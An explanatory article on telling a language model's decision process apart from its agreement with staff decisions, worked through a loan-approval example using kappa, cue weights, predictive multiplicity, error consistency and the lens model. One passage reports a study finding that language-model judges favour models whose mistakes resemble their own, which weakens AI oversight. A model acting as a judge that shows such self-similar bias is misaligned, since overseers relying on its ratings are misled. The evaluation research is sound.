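# Process alignment and output agreement: what a model's matching decisions show about how it decides

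## What it means to decide alike and to reason alike

Suppose a loan office is considering letting a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write) approve or refuse credit applications. To test the model, the office runs it on 1,000 old files and compares its decisions with those of the staff. They agree on 900 files. The *output agreement*, which is the share of cases on which the model and the organisation reach the same decision, is therefore 90%.

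The office knows that the model would have reproduced most of its past decisions. Presumably it also wants to know whether the model decides as the staff do, considering the same facts and giving them the same importance, since otherwise there is little reason to expect the agreement to last. *Process alignment* is the degree to which a model's way of deciding matches the way the office wants it to decide. A model can have high output agreement and very poor process alignment, as a toy example shows.

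### The terms, on five applicants

A *cue* is a fact about a case that a decider can use. Three examples are monthly income, missed payments in the past two years, and years at the current address. Suppose the staff in effect start with monthly income in thousands of euros, subtract one point for each missed payment, ignore years at the current address, and approve anyone who scores 2 or more.

The *cue weight* is how strongly a cue moves the decisions while the other cues stay fixed. For the staff, it is +1 per thousand euros, −1 per missed payment and 0 per year at the address. The *threshold* is the score at which a decider switches from no to yes, here 2. The weights, the threshold and the way the cues combine (here, addition) make up the *decision policy*, the mapping from the facts of a case to a decision. The *target policy* is the decision policy that the office wants the model to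 follow. In this example it is the staff's own, but an office could instead choose its written lending rules, which may differ.

The model could instead use a policy that takes income in thousands, adds half a point for each year at the current address, ignores missed payments, and approves at 4.

| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Years at address | Staff score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
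| A | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4, approve | 7, approve |
| B | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3, approve | 5, approve |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1, refuse | 3.5, refuse |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, refuse | 2.5, refuse |
| E | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3, approve | 3, refuse |

The model agrees perfectly with the office on applicants A to D, even though it doesn't use missed payments. In these files, the people who miss payments have also moved recently, so a recent move predicts the same decisions. A cue that predicts the decision in the available data but isn't part of the target policy is called a *shortcut*. This one gives the wrong decision for applicant E, who has always paid on time but moved last month. If the old files contain few people like E, the office will see only a high agreement rate.

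Real staff seldom have a formula, so researchers have to estimate their weights from their decisions, usually by regression. Regression takes many cases, each with its cues and its decision, and finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the cues closest to the decisions. Each cue's weight estimates how much the decision would shift if that cue changed by one unit and the others stayed the same. Estimating cue weights this way is called *policy capturing*, and it works on a model's decisions as well as on a person's.

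### Agreement that comes for free

An agreement rate also depends on how often each side says yes. If the office approves 70% of its applicants, a model that approves everyone will agree with it 70% of the time without having read a single file. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that two deciders with these approval rates would reach by chance, and divides by the most that they could have gained over chance:

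κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the model that approves everyone, chance agreement is 0.7 × 1 (both approve) plus 0.3 × 0 (both reject), or 0.7. Observed agreement is also 0.7, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

The loan office's 90% agreement can therefore mean different things. If staff and model each approve 70% of applicants, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 and kappa is about 0.76, which is respectable. If each approves 95%, chance agreement is 0.905, and the same 90% gives a kappa slightly below zero. In the second case, the staff refused 50 of the 1,000 applicants and the model refused 50 others, so the model approved everyone the staff refused.

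So kappa is well worth reporting. It does nothing about the shortcut, though. On applicants A to D the model's kappa is exactly 1.

### Why an office might care

An office that only wants to clear a backlog of ordinary files might reasonably ignore how the model decides, but the model's method matters when circumstances change. If rents go up and reliable payers begin to move house more often, applicants like E become common, and a model that matched the staff on last year's files starts refusing people whom the staff would have approved. The office may also owe refused applicants a reason, and "you missed two payments" is not the true reason if the model never used the missed payments. The model could also discriminate. A short time at the current address might be a proxy for recent immigration, and the model could turn down recent immigrants whom the staff would have accepted while the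 overall agreement rate stayed high.

Researchers have begun to build evaluations for organisations, such as *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating "organization-specific policy alignment". An evaluation that scores only the answers measures output agreement with what the organisation wants. A model can give those answers and still weigh the factors behind them wrongly, a mismatch that Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, call process misalignment.

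### Four things "the same process" can mean

Saying that a model follows "the same process" as the staff could be any of these claims:

- The cue weights are the same. Income and missed payments move the model's decisions as strongly as they move the staff's.
- The rule is the same, including the order of the steps. One clerk adds everything up, while another first throws out anybody with three missed payments and only then looks at income.
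- The stated reasons are the same. The model's explanations cite the facts that the staff cite in their letters.
- The internal computation is the same. Whatever happens between reading the file and giving the answer passes through corresponding states.

Process alignment can mean alignment of cue weights, of the rule, of reasons or of internal computation, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. Two clerks can have identical cue weights although one adds up a score in a single pass and the other works through a checklist point by point. Two clerks can apply an identical rule and write different letters because one prefers to cite a less embarrassing reason than the applicant's payment record. Two clerks can also write the same letter after reaching the decision in different ways. A stated reason is a *faithful explanation* if it names what in fact drove the decision, but the wording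 of a letter cannot guarantee that it does. A claim of process alignment therefore needs to specify which level is meant.

### Hoffman's clinicians

The problem is much older than language models. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, proposed regression weights as a rigorous way to describe how clinicians turn test scores and symptoms into a judgement. In one of his illustrations, two judges each rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then repeated the ratings some days later so that he could check their consistency. A weighted sum of the nine items correlated 0.95 with one judge's ratings and 0.83 with the other's. After a correction for the judges' inconsistency, the sum predicted the first judge's ratings almost perfectly but left about 18% of the variance in the second judge's ratings unexplained.

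Hoffman also asked the judges to spread 100 points over the nine items according to how much each had mattered to them. The less predictable judge's points matched the fitted weights well. The formula predicted the other judge's decisions almost perfectly, but that judge's points were further from the weights. Two people are too few to prove much, but they show that a formula can fit someone's decisions closely without matching that person's own account of them.

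A counselling psychologist whom Hoffman calls D rated people's sociability from eight personality scales and described at length how he did it. Among other things, he said he looked for an overall pattern and counted certain pairs of scales only when both were extreme. Hoffman built an equation from this description, with products for the pairs and extra weight on extreme scores. Its results correlated 0.88 with D's actual ratings, while those of a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman suspected that people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but admitted that it was perhaps reckless to generalise from such data.

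D was not necessarily adding up, however. Hoffman argued that even if a model predicted every judgement perfectly, nobody could claim to have discovered the mental process. For example, when X and Y are positive, the formulas X + Y and √(X² + 2XY + Y²) always give the same number, so nobody can tell from the judgements which of the two a judge is "using". Hoffman called a regression equation a *paramorphic* representation of a judge, borrowing the term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have different crystal structures, but both are calcium carbonate, so a chemist who determines only their composition will describe them identically. Similarly, a regression equation can describe a judge's decisions correctly without showing the process that produced them.

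This did not trouble Hoffman, who wanted only predictions and testable consequences from a model. The algebra is not much of a problem for a loan office either. Two formulas that agree on every possible applicant treat every applicant alike, so the office doesn't need to know which one it is using. The practical danger comes from policies that agree on the old files but decide differently on applicant E.

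### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists have two terms for this distinction, which Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) attributed to Fodor, citing his 1968 book *Psychological Explanation*. Two procedures are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. According to Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, they are *strongly equivalent* if their intermediate states also correspond one to one and occur in the same order.

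Buller discusses an example of Flanagan's that separates the two problems nicely. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns 1 to 5. A tester who stops there will conclude that it hands back whatever it gets. But for 6 it returns 126. The rule was

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

and the long product is zero for each of the first five inputs, so that part of the rule was invisible. One more test was enough to reveal it. Now suppose that the programmer wrote the last step as "+ (2n − n)" instead of "+ n". The computer then goes through different states on its way to the answer, and no input whatsoever will bring the difference out. Flanagan was inclined to accept both descriptions as good explanations of the computer. Buller objects that they are rival hypotheses about what the machine does, and that at most one of them can be true.

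By this standard, the loan office's 90% does not meet even weak equivalence. Even at 100%, the office would be in the same position as the tester who stopped at 5.

Fodor had made a related argument in *Explanations in Psychology*. He argued that a theory can predict behaviour by assigning an organism internal states, such as memories, drives and strategies, and describing them only by what they do. Such a theory is compatible with indefinitely many mechanisms and does not establish which one the organism has. Similarly, a mechanic can know that something in the engine lifts the valves without knowing what it is.

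Pylyshyn argues in *What is Cognitive Science?* that researchers can get from weak to strong equivalence without looking inside the system, by collecting observations other than the answers themselves. In an experiment by Sternberg that he describes, people memorised a few letters, then saw a single letter on a screen and pressed a button to indicate whether it was one of them. The longer the list, the longer they took. If people ran through the list and stopped at a match, each extra letter should have added about twice as much time when the answer was no as when it was yes. It added the same amount in both cases, which suggests that they searched to the end of the list even after finding the letter, though Pylyshyn notes that disagreements about this persist. Researchers could not have raised the question from a record of correct and incorrect answers alone. Asking people how they did it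 sometimes helps, he adds, but they report what they think they were doing, which may not be what they did.

Another of Pylyshyn's examples is closer to the loan office's situation. A box puts out electrical pulses, and an observer notices that a double pulse reliably comes before a single one, except after one longer pattern. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent German words instead, the pattern would disappear, even though the wiring was unchanged. A pattern in a model's decisions may likewise come more from the files in the test than from the model, which can be checked by giving the model different files.

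### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Block imagines the extreme case, a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation on any subject. The number of conversations that fit into an hour is enormous but finite, so a very large team of programmers could in principle write down every one in which one side's replies are sensible. The machine finds a stored conversation that matches what has been typed so far and types its next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

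*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour disqualifies it, not the nature of its internal processes. The loan office doesn't need to settle that dispute. It needs only the much weaker claim that recalling stored answers and carefully weighing cues can produce the same decisions on the same 1,000 files. This could happen in practice if the model's training text included the old files and their outcomes. The model could then score very well by recalling the staff's decisions, and the score would not show how it would decide on a new applicant.

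## What agreement rates can and cannot reveal

The staff and the model agreed on applicants A to D despite their different policies, but those were only four invented files. An office with 1,000 real files might reasonably hope that a wrong policy would cause a disagreement on at least one of them. Whether it does depends mainly on how strongly the cues are correlated.

### Income against savings

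Suppose one decider looks only at applicants' income and another only at their savings, and each approves the top half of applicants on its own measure. Among these applicants, the correlation between income and savings is 0.9. How often do the two deciders agree?

The first step is to find the correlation r between their scores:

r = a′Σb / √(a′Σa · b′Σb)

Here a and b are the two deciders' lists of cue weights, and Σ is the table of correlations between the cues, with each cue on a scale where its standard deviation is 1. To get a′Σb, pair every cue in the first policy with every cue in the second, multiply the two weights by the correlation between the two cues, and add up the results. The denominator adjusts for the spread of each score, so that r stays between −1 and 1. (If a and b come from regressions on two deciders' decisions, r is the *matching index*, G, which appears in the lens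 model equation.)

The income decider's weights are (1, 0) and the savings decider's are (0, 1). The only non-zero term in a′Σb pairs income with savings, so a′Σb is 1 × 1 × 0.9. Each score has a variance of 1, so r is also 0.9.

The second step turns r into an agreement rate. If the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and both deciders put their threshold at the median, then

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

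The formula can be derived geometrically. If we plot the applicants as a cloud of points and stretch the axes until the cloud is round, each decider's threshold is a straight line through the middle, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other. The lines meet at an angle of arccos(r), and the deciders disagree only about the applicants in the two wedges of that angle. A round cloud is equally dense in every direction, so these wedges hold a share arccos(r)/π of the applicants. For r = 0.9, the angle is about 26 degrees out of 180, so the deciders disagree on about 14% of applicants and agree on the other 86%.

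These two policies have nothing in common. Their *weight cosine*, the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, is 0, where identical weights would give 1. Kappa doesn't reveal this difference either. Each decider approves half the applicants, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.71. Real incomes are skewed rather than bell-shaped, which would change these figures somewhat but not the reason for them.

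The table shows what happens to two pairs of policies when only the correlation between income and savings changes.

| Correlation of income and savings | Income only against savings only | Income + 2 × savings against 2 × income + savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 88% |
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| −0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| −0.8 | 20% | 50% |

The policies in each column are the same from top to bottom, yet agreement in the last column falls from near-perfect to chance level. An agreement rate depends on both the two policies and the files they are applied to, much as the pattern in Pylyshyn's box of pulses depended on the language of the messages.

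The cues don't need to be strongly correlated if there are enough of them. For example, a long application might have 40 cues, each with a moderate correlation of 0.5 with every other. If one decider adds up the first 20 and the other adds up the last 20, the correlation between their totals, r, is 200/210, or 0.95. They then agree on 90% of the applicants despite using none of the same cues. This is a particular concern with language models because an office will usually give them whole files instead of two numbers.

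### The flat maximum

Psychologists came across this in research on prediction. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports five comparisons that Dawes and Corrigan had put together in 1974. In each, judges predicted an outcome from several cues, such as a student's grades from test scores and peer ratings. Dawes and Corrigan fitted a weighted sum of the cues to each judge's predictions, then tried other weights, including random ones. They fixed the sign of each random weight beforehand and drew its size by chance, 10,000 times per comparison. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

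| Outcome | Judges | Judges' fitted weights | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by Oregon faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
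| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Except for the ellipses, the judges' own weights predicted about as well as random weights or somewhat worse. Equal weights predicted better than both in every case. So someone who knows only how well a judge predicts knows almost nothing about that judge's weights, except that most of them probably have the right sign.

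Dawes used the term *flat maximum* for this. Weights can be far from the best ones without much loss of accuracy, though some departures reduce it more than others. For the psychiatric patients, equal weights reached 0.34 when the best possible weights reached 0.46, and weights fitted to one set of patients still reached 0.46 on others.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explained the plateau. Suppose a single cue correlates at 0.9 with the outcome. The best weight for it is also 0.9, which explains 81% of the variance. Using another weight reduces the explained variance by the square of the error in the weight, which is tiny when the error is small. A weight of 0.8 or 1.0 reduces it by only 0.1² = 0.01, or one percentage point.

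For several uncorrelated cues, the losses add up. Wainer considered k cues whose best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and gave them all a weight of 0.5. He printed an expected loss of k/96 of the variance, but his integral omits the density of the spread. Including it gives k/48, or about 6% for three cues, which is still modest. With enough positively correlated cues, as in the application with 40, virtually any weighting produces the same predictions, according to a theorem that Wilks proved in 1938 and Wainer cites.

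All this helps someone who only wants good predictions, but for the same reason it hinders an office that wants to find out how a model weighs the facts.

But the flat maximum requires each weight to have the right sign. A model that counts missed payments in the applicant's favour will soon visibly disagree with the staff, unless the other cues outweigh that one. Each cue must also affect the decision in the same direction across its whole range, whatever the values of the other cues. If the staff like to see one or two existing loans but are wary of both none and five, no single weight on the number of loans can reproduce that preference. Finally, the cues must not be negatively correlated, and in the table of income and savings the flat maximum has disappeared by the bottom row.

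Negative correlations arise naturally among borderline applicants. Somebody with a high income who only just reaches the threshold must have low savings, or they would have cleared it easily. High income therefore goes with low savings in this group, even if the two are positively correlated in the population. The office also most needs the weights to be right for these applicants.

### Equally good models, different people

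Machine-learning researchers often find that many models fit the same data about equally well, which they call the *Rashomon effect* after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) asked how differently such models treat individual people.

They used eight datasets about American defendants and prisoners, with between about 5,000 and 115,000 people in each. The task was to predict whether someone would be arrested again or, in one case, fail to appear in court. For each dataset they first found the weighted sum with the lowest error rate. They then searched for competitors, which were other weighted sums with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, and counted two things:

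- *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one competitor.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that changes under any single competitor.

Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. In the arrest records that ProPublica journalists collected to study COMPAS, a commercial risk score, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. In the ProPublica data on violent crime, model choice could change the prediction for 72.9% of African-Americans, compared with 37.2% of white people.

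The age scores in the arrest data bear directly on the loan office's question. The best policy scored people aged 25 or under 0.5 points higher than people in the middle age group. A competitor with the same error rate and almost identical predictions scored them 10.3 points higher, on a comparable scale. A 22-year-old defendant would surely want to know which of the two was in use, but could not tell from the error rate.

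These models got about a third of cases wrong, so they had a lot of room to differ. Marx and colleagues proved that discrepancy can't exceed twice the best model's error rate plus the tolerance (here, one percentage point). When two yes/no models differ about a person, one of them must be wrong, so they can't have more differences than their combined number of errors. The same bound applies if "wrong" means "differs from the staff". Two language models that each match the staff on 90% of files may therefore contradict each other on as many as 20%. At 99% each, the bound falls to 2%, so very high agreement does determine nearly all the decisions on files of the same kind, though it doesn't necessarily determine the weights.

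Two models can make the same decisions but give different scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, a 2022 follow-up, includes an artificial example with 400 cases in which two models make identical yes/no predictions, but one puts the risk for a particular case at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. An office that can get scores or probabilities from its model should probably compare them as well as the decisions.

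### Underspecification

Researchers studying multiplicity searched for competing models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that an ordinary training procedure can produce them by accident. They call a procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data.

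The researchers repeatedly trained the same type of model on the same data, changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed (the number used to generate a model's random starting values). The resulting models did equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently on stress tests, such as images from a different source or separate scores for different groups of people. This happened in all the areas they tested, which were computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records.

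The spread in stress-test results matters more here than the average. Some identically trained models did well and others badly, depending on the random seed, because the training data didn't determine how they would do on the test. Sometimes a shortcut is the best way to score well on the available data, but that alone would make all the models fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Any well-trained model would have learned to use the ink, because it showed which lesions a doctor had found suspicious.

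An office that uses a ready-made language model picks a prompt and a model version rather than a random seed. If two prompts both reach 90% agreement, that figure gives the office no reason to prefer either, and it may be choosing between two quite different policies without knowing it.

Work since then has mostly made the problem easier to measure. Marx and colleagues had warned against casual checks. When they compared 1,100 models that differed only in a technical setting, they found an ambiguity of 10% in the arrest data, where the exhaustive search had found 44%. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports one test in which a small set of models closely approximated the ambiguity among about 2 million. The set must be diverse, with variation in the training data as well as in the models' settings. An organisation that trains its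 own models could run this check.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes earlier findings that competing models disagree most near the decision boundary and that this disagreement affects minorities more. It proposes corrections that reduce the disagreement but lose some accuracy. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes methods that search among equally good models for one that discriminates less. Similarly, an office with several models that match its staff equally well could pick the one whose weights it prefers, if it has a way to find out the weights.

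### Which files they get wrong

An agreement rate leaves out most of the information in 1,000 decisions. Two competent deciders will agree on the easy files because both are right about them, whatever their methods. Their mistakes reveal more about how they decide. If both get the same unusual files wrong, they plausibly have similar habits.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a measure of this called *error consistency*. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of cases that two deciders get right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on p₁ · p₂ of the cases and both wrong on (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

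expected overlap = p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The observed overlap is the share of cases that both decision-makers get right or both get wrong. Error consistency is kappa computed from the observed overlap and the overlap expected by chance.

Suppose a senior panel re-examines the loan office's 1,000 files and settles the correct decision for each. The staff were right on 900 and so was the model. The expected overlap is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Now suppose that 50 of the staff's 100 errors are also errors of the model. Then both are wrong on 50 files and both are right on 850, the observed overlap is 0.90, and

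κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

With only 10 shared errors, kappa would be 0, and with all 100 shared it would be 1.

In a yes/no task, two deciders who are both wrong must have given the same answer, so the observed overlap of 0.90 is the same figure as the output agreement. For an office that approves 70% of applicants, this 90% agreement would give a fairly high Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Error consistency is lower because it also discounts the agreement that comes from both deciders usually being right. Calculating it requires someone to establish the right answers. Repayment records aren't enough, because nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

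Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and to image-recognition networks. Both sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. Both were right about 96% of the time on ordinary photographs, which left few errors to compare, so the researchers also used line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard network, reached only 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system and which predicted the firing of monkeys' neurons unusually well, reached 0.066. The two networks had an error consistency of 0.711 with each other. CORnet-S therefore made mostly the same mistakes as ResNet-50, and its overlap with human mistakes was barely above chance.

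The figure of 0.331 is the right baseline for the other numbers, since people can't be expected to resemble a machine more than they resemble each other. An office should likewise measure how consistent its clerks' errors are with one another before it judges the model. Low consistency doesn't necessarily mean that two clerks follow different policies, because clerks with exactly the same policy would have unrelated errors if all their errors were slips of attention. In this experiment people's errors did overlap, so slips can't fully explain the gap between people and networks.

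Even perfect consistency would establish only weak equivalence. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures that put any list into the same order by different steps.

### Language models share their mistakes

Error consistency treats all wrong answers as the same, which is a problem when there are more than two possible answers. Two models that are always wrong count as perfectly consistent even if they never choose the same wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects this with a measure called CAPA, which also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

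For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The average of these sums over all questions replaces observed agreement in the kappa formula. If one model gives yes a probability of 49% and another gives it 51%, their decisions count as a disagreement, but CAPA's observed agreement is about 0.5, the same as for two coin tosses. For expected agreement, CAPA assumes two unrelated models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

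Goel and colleagues then compared 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend in a separate comparison. It also describes a pair of models, one from Google and one from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Neither company has announced any connection between the two models.

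Newer studies report similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made no real difference. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

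Some of the agreement between language models can be explained without assuming that they all reason alike. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the correct one, and they will look more alike the better they get. A badly worded question with one very attractive wrong option would also lead models with different methods to the same wrong answer. The first explanation applies less to forecasts, since events determine the correct answers.

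A second language model's approval is weak evidence that the first one's decisions are right. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more capable Llama model's. Agreement with the office's staff is better evidence, because their mistakes are probably different from the model's.

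### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement can identify a policy when the cues in the files are uncorrelated. Σ then drops out of the formula for r, and r equals the weight cosine, so the agreement rate directly measures the angle between the two lists of weights.

Suppose the staff weigh income and savings equally and the model agrees with them on 95% of files. If the two cues have a correlation of 0.9, the model could be giving income more than five times the weight of savings. If the cues are uncorrelated, neither weight can be more than about 1.4 times the other. Both figures assume that the model adds up the two cues and that the staff and the model each approve half the applicants. The same agreement rate therefore narrows the range of possible weights much more when it is measured on files with uncorrelated cues.

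At the other extreme, when one cue can be calculated exactly from another, infinitely many weightings give the same score to every file. Lecture notes on regression from Carnegie Mellon suggest either dropping one of the cues or getting data in which they are not tied together. Dropping a cue is fine for prediction, but an office that wants to know which of the two its model uses needs different files.

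The files must also be varied enough to include unusual combinations, such as a high income with no savings, and new to the model, which might otherwise recall the decisions. Even then, agreement rules out only the rival policies that would have produced different answers. An untested input could still reveal a more complicated policy, just as Flanagan's computer looked simple until someone typed in a 6.

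Ruling out a close rival policy takes many random files. If two policies differ on 2% of cases, the probability that n random files include none of those cases is 0.98ⁿ. An office therefore needs 149 files for at least a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference. If the policies differ on 0.2% of cases, it needs about 1,500.

This assumes that the staff apply their own policy perfectly. If tiredness or haste makes them depart from it on 5% of files, one disagreement doesn't show that the model has a different policy. A model with exactly the staff's policy would agree with them on 95% of files, and a model with the rival policy would agree on 93.2%. Telling these two rates apart, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes roughly 1,800 random files.

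It takes far less work to look for the files on which the policies differ. The office can write down the policy it wants and the rival it fears, apply both to its archive, and pull out the files where the results differ. On those files, a model with the right policy would match the staff 95% of the time and a model with the rival policy 5% of the time, so going by the majority result on three files would identify the wrong policy less than 1% of the time. Staff are probably less consistent on these files than on ordinary ones, so a careful office would use a few dozen. If the archive has no such files, the office has to invent them, as researchers have done to catch networks that had learned the wrong rule but still passed their ordinary tests.

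## Regression on human decisions: the lens model

An office can't look for files on which two policies differ unless it can write both policies down, and its staff have probably never written theirs. Policy capturing uses the staff's decisions to approximate their policy. Psychologists and personnel researchers have applied it to people for more than half a century, so its weaknesses are well known, and most of them also apply to language models.

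### Capturing a policy step by step

The office first chooses the cues and turns each one into a number. Monthly income is already a number, and self-employment can be coded as 1 or 0. The tone of a covering letter is harder to code. If nobody codes it, it gets no weight in the regression, however much it influences the staff.

Next, the office collects decisions. It can take them from real cases, as Barclay and York (2003) did in *Clear Logic and Fuzzy Guidance*. They studied a committee that had to turn a vague directive into merit raises, and related three raters' evaluations of 36 faculty members to the raises those members received. The committee had been consistent, and its policy was similar to what simple counting would have produced.

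The office can also invent cases. Sherer, Schwab and Heneman (1987) gave supervisors at a private hospital descriptions of employees and asked what raise each should get. The employees differed in performance (average or superior), consistency of performance, current salary (low, medium or high), and whether another organisation had offered them a job. Because the researchers wrote the descriptions, they knew which facts each supervisor had. The factors that shaped the raises varied appreciably between supervisors.

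The third step is to run the regression. Ordinary regression works for ratings or pay raises, but for yes/no decisions analysts usually prefer logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum to the odds of approval. Only the ratios between the weights describe a yes/no policy, because doubling all the weights and the threshold would leave every decision unchanged. If the weights are +0.2 per thousand euros of income and −0.2 per missed payment, one missed payment cancels out a thousand euros of income.

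Finally, the office uses the fitted weights to predict decisions that it kept out of the regression, because regression finds some pattern even in random ratings. With eight cues and 20 cases, it will on average account for 8/19, or 42%, of the variance in such ratings, but the weights would not help predict random ratings for new cases.

### Brunswik's lens

The psychologist Egon Brunswik studied how people judge things they can't observe directly. A loan officer, for example, doesn't know whether an applicant will repay and has to rely on cues that are more or less reliably related to repayment. In Brunswik's *lens model*, the cues stand between the outcome and the judgement like a lens. On one side, the cues are related to the outcome, and on the other, the judge uses them to form a judgement.

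Psychologists fit a regression to each side, using the same cases and the same cues. The *lens model equation*, which Tucker published in 1964, then breaks down the correlation between judgements and outcomes:

r = G · R₁ · R₂ + C · √(1 − R₁²) · √(1 − R₂²)

- r is the judge's *achievement*, the correlation between the judgements and the true outcomes.
- R₁ is the predictability of the world, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
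- R₂ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best predicts those.
- G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge's weights are proportional to the world's.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained.

The equation follows from how ordinary regression splits each outcome and each judgement into a predicted value plus a leftover. Regression makes the leftovers uncorrelated with every cue, so the predictions on one side can't correlate with the leftovers on the other. That leaves the correlation between the two sets of predictions (G) and the correlation between the two sets of leftovers (C). If outcomes and judgements both have a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have a standard deviation of R and the leftovers √(1 − R²), and these are the remaining factors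 in the equation.

If a loan officer has a consistency of 0.8 and a G of 0.9, the cues predict repayment at 0.6, and C is zero, then achievement is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43. Even with perfect weights and consistency, the officer would reach only 0.6, because the cues don't predict repayment any better than that.

The derivation also holds when the outcome is somebody else's judgement rather than an event in the world. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, mention 1960s research on conflict that used the equation this way, with one person's judgements as the standard for another's. The loan office can put its staff's decisions on one side of the lens and the language model's on the other. R₁ is then the staff's consistency, R₂ is the model's, and G measures how similarly their fitted policies score the same files. C is positive if the two also depart from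 those policies in the same direction on the same files, for example because both respond to the tone of the covering letter.

### The same weights, different decisions

Deciders with different weights can agree, as the flat maximum shows, but the lens model equation shows that deciders with the same weights can also disagree. Suppose staff and model have identical weights (G = 1), but each side's scores correlate at only 0.7 with the scores predicted from the cues, and the parts the cues don't predict are unrelated (C = 0). The two sets of scores then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the scores follow a bell curve and each side approves the higher-scoring half of applicants, the arcsine formula from the income-and-savings example gives an agreement rate of about 66%. An office might well reject such a model for deciding differently from its staff, even though both weigh the cues identically.

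The table compares this pair with three others.

| Staff and model | G | R₁ | R₂ | C | r | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, both inconsistent | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 66% |
| Same weights, only the staff inconsistent | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | – | 0.70 | 75% |
| Different weights, both consistent | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | – | 0.70 | 75% |
| Same weights, strong shared influence outside the listed cues | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 85% |

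The two pairs at 75% call for opposite responses. In one, the model has the right policy and the staff are erratic. In the other, the staff and the model are both perfectly consistent but follow different policies. For example, the staff might weigh income and savings equally while the model uses only income, in files where income and savings are uncorrelated. The regressions can distinguish these situations even though the agreement rate is the same in both.

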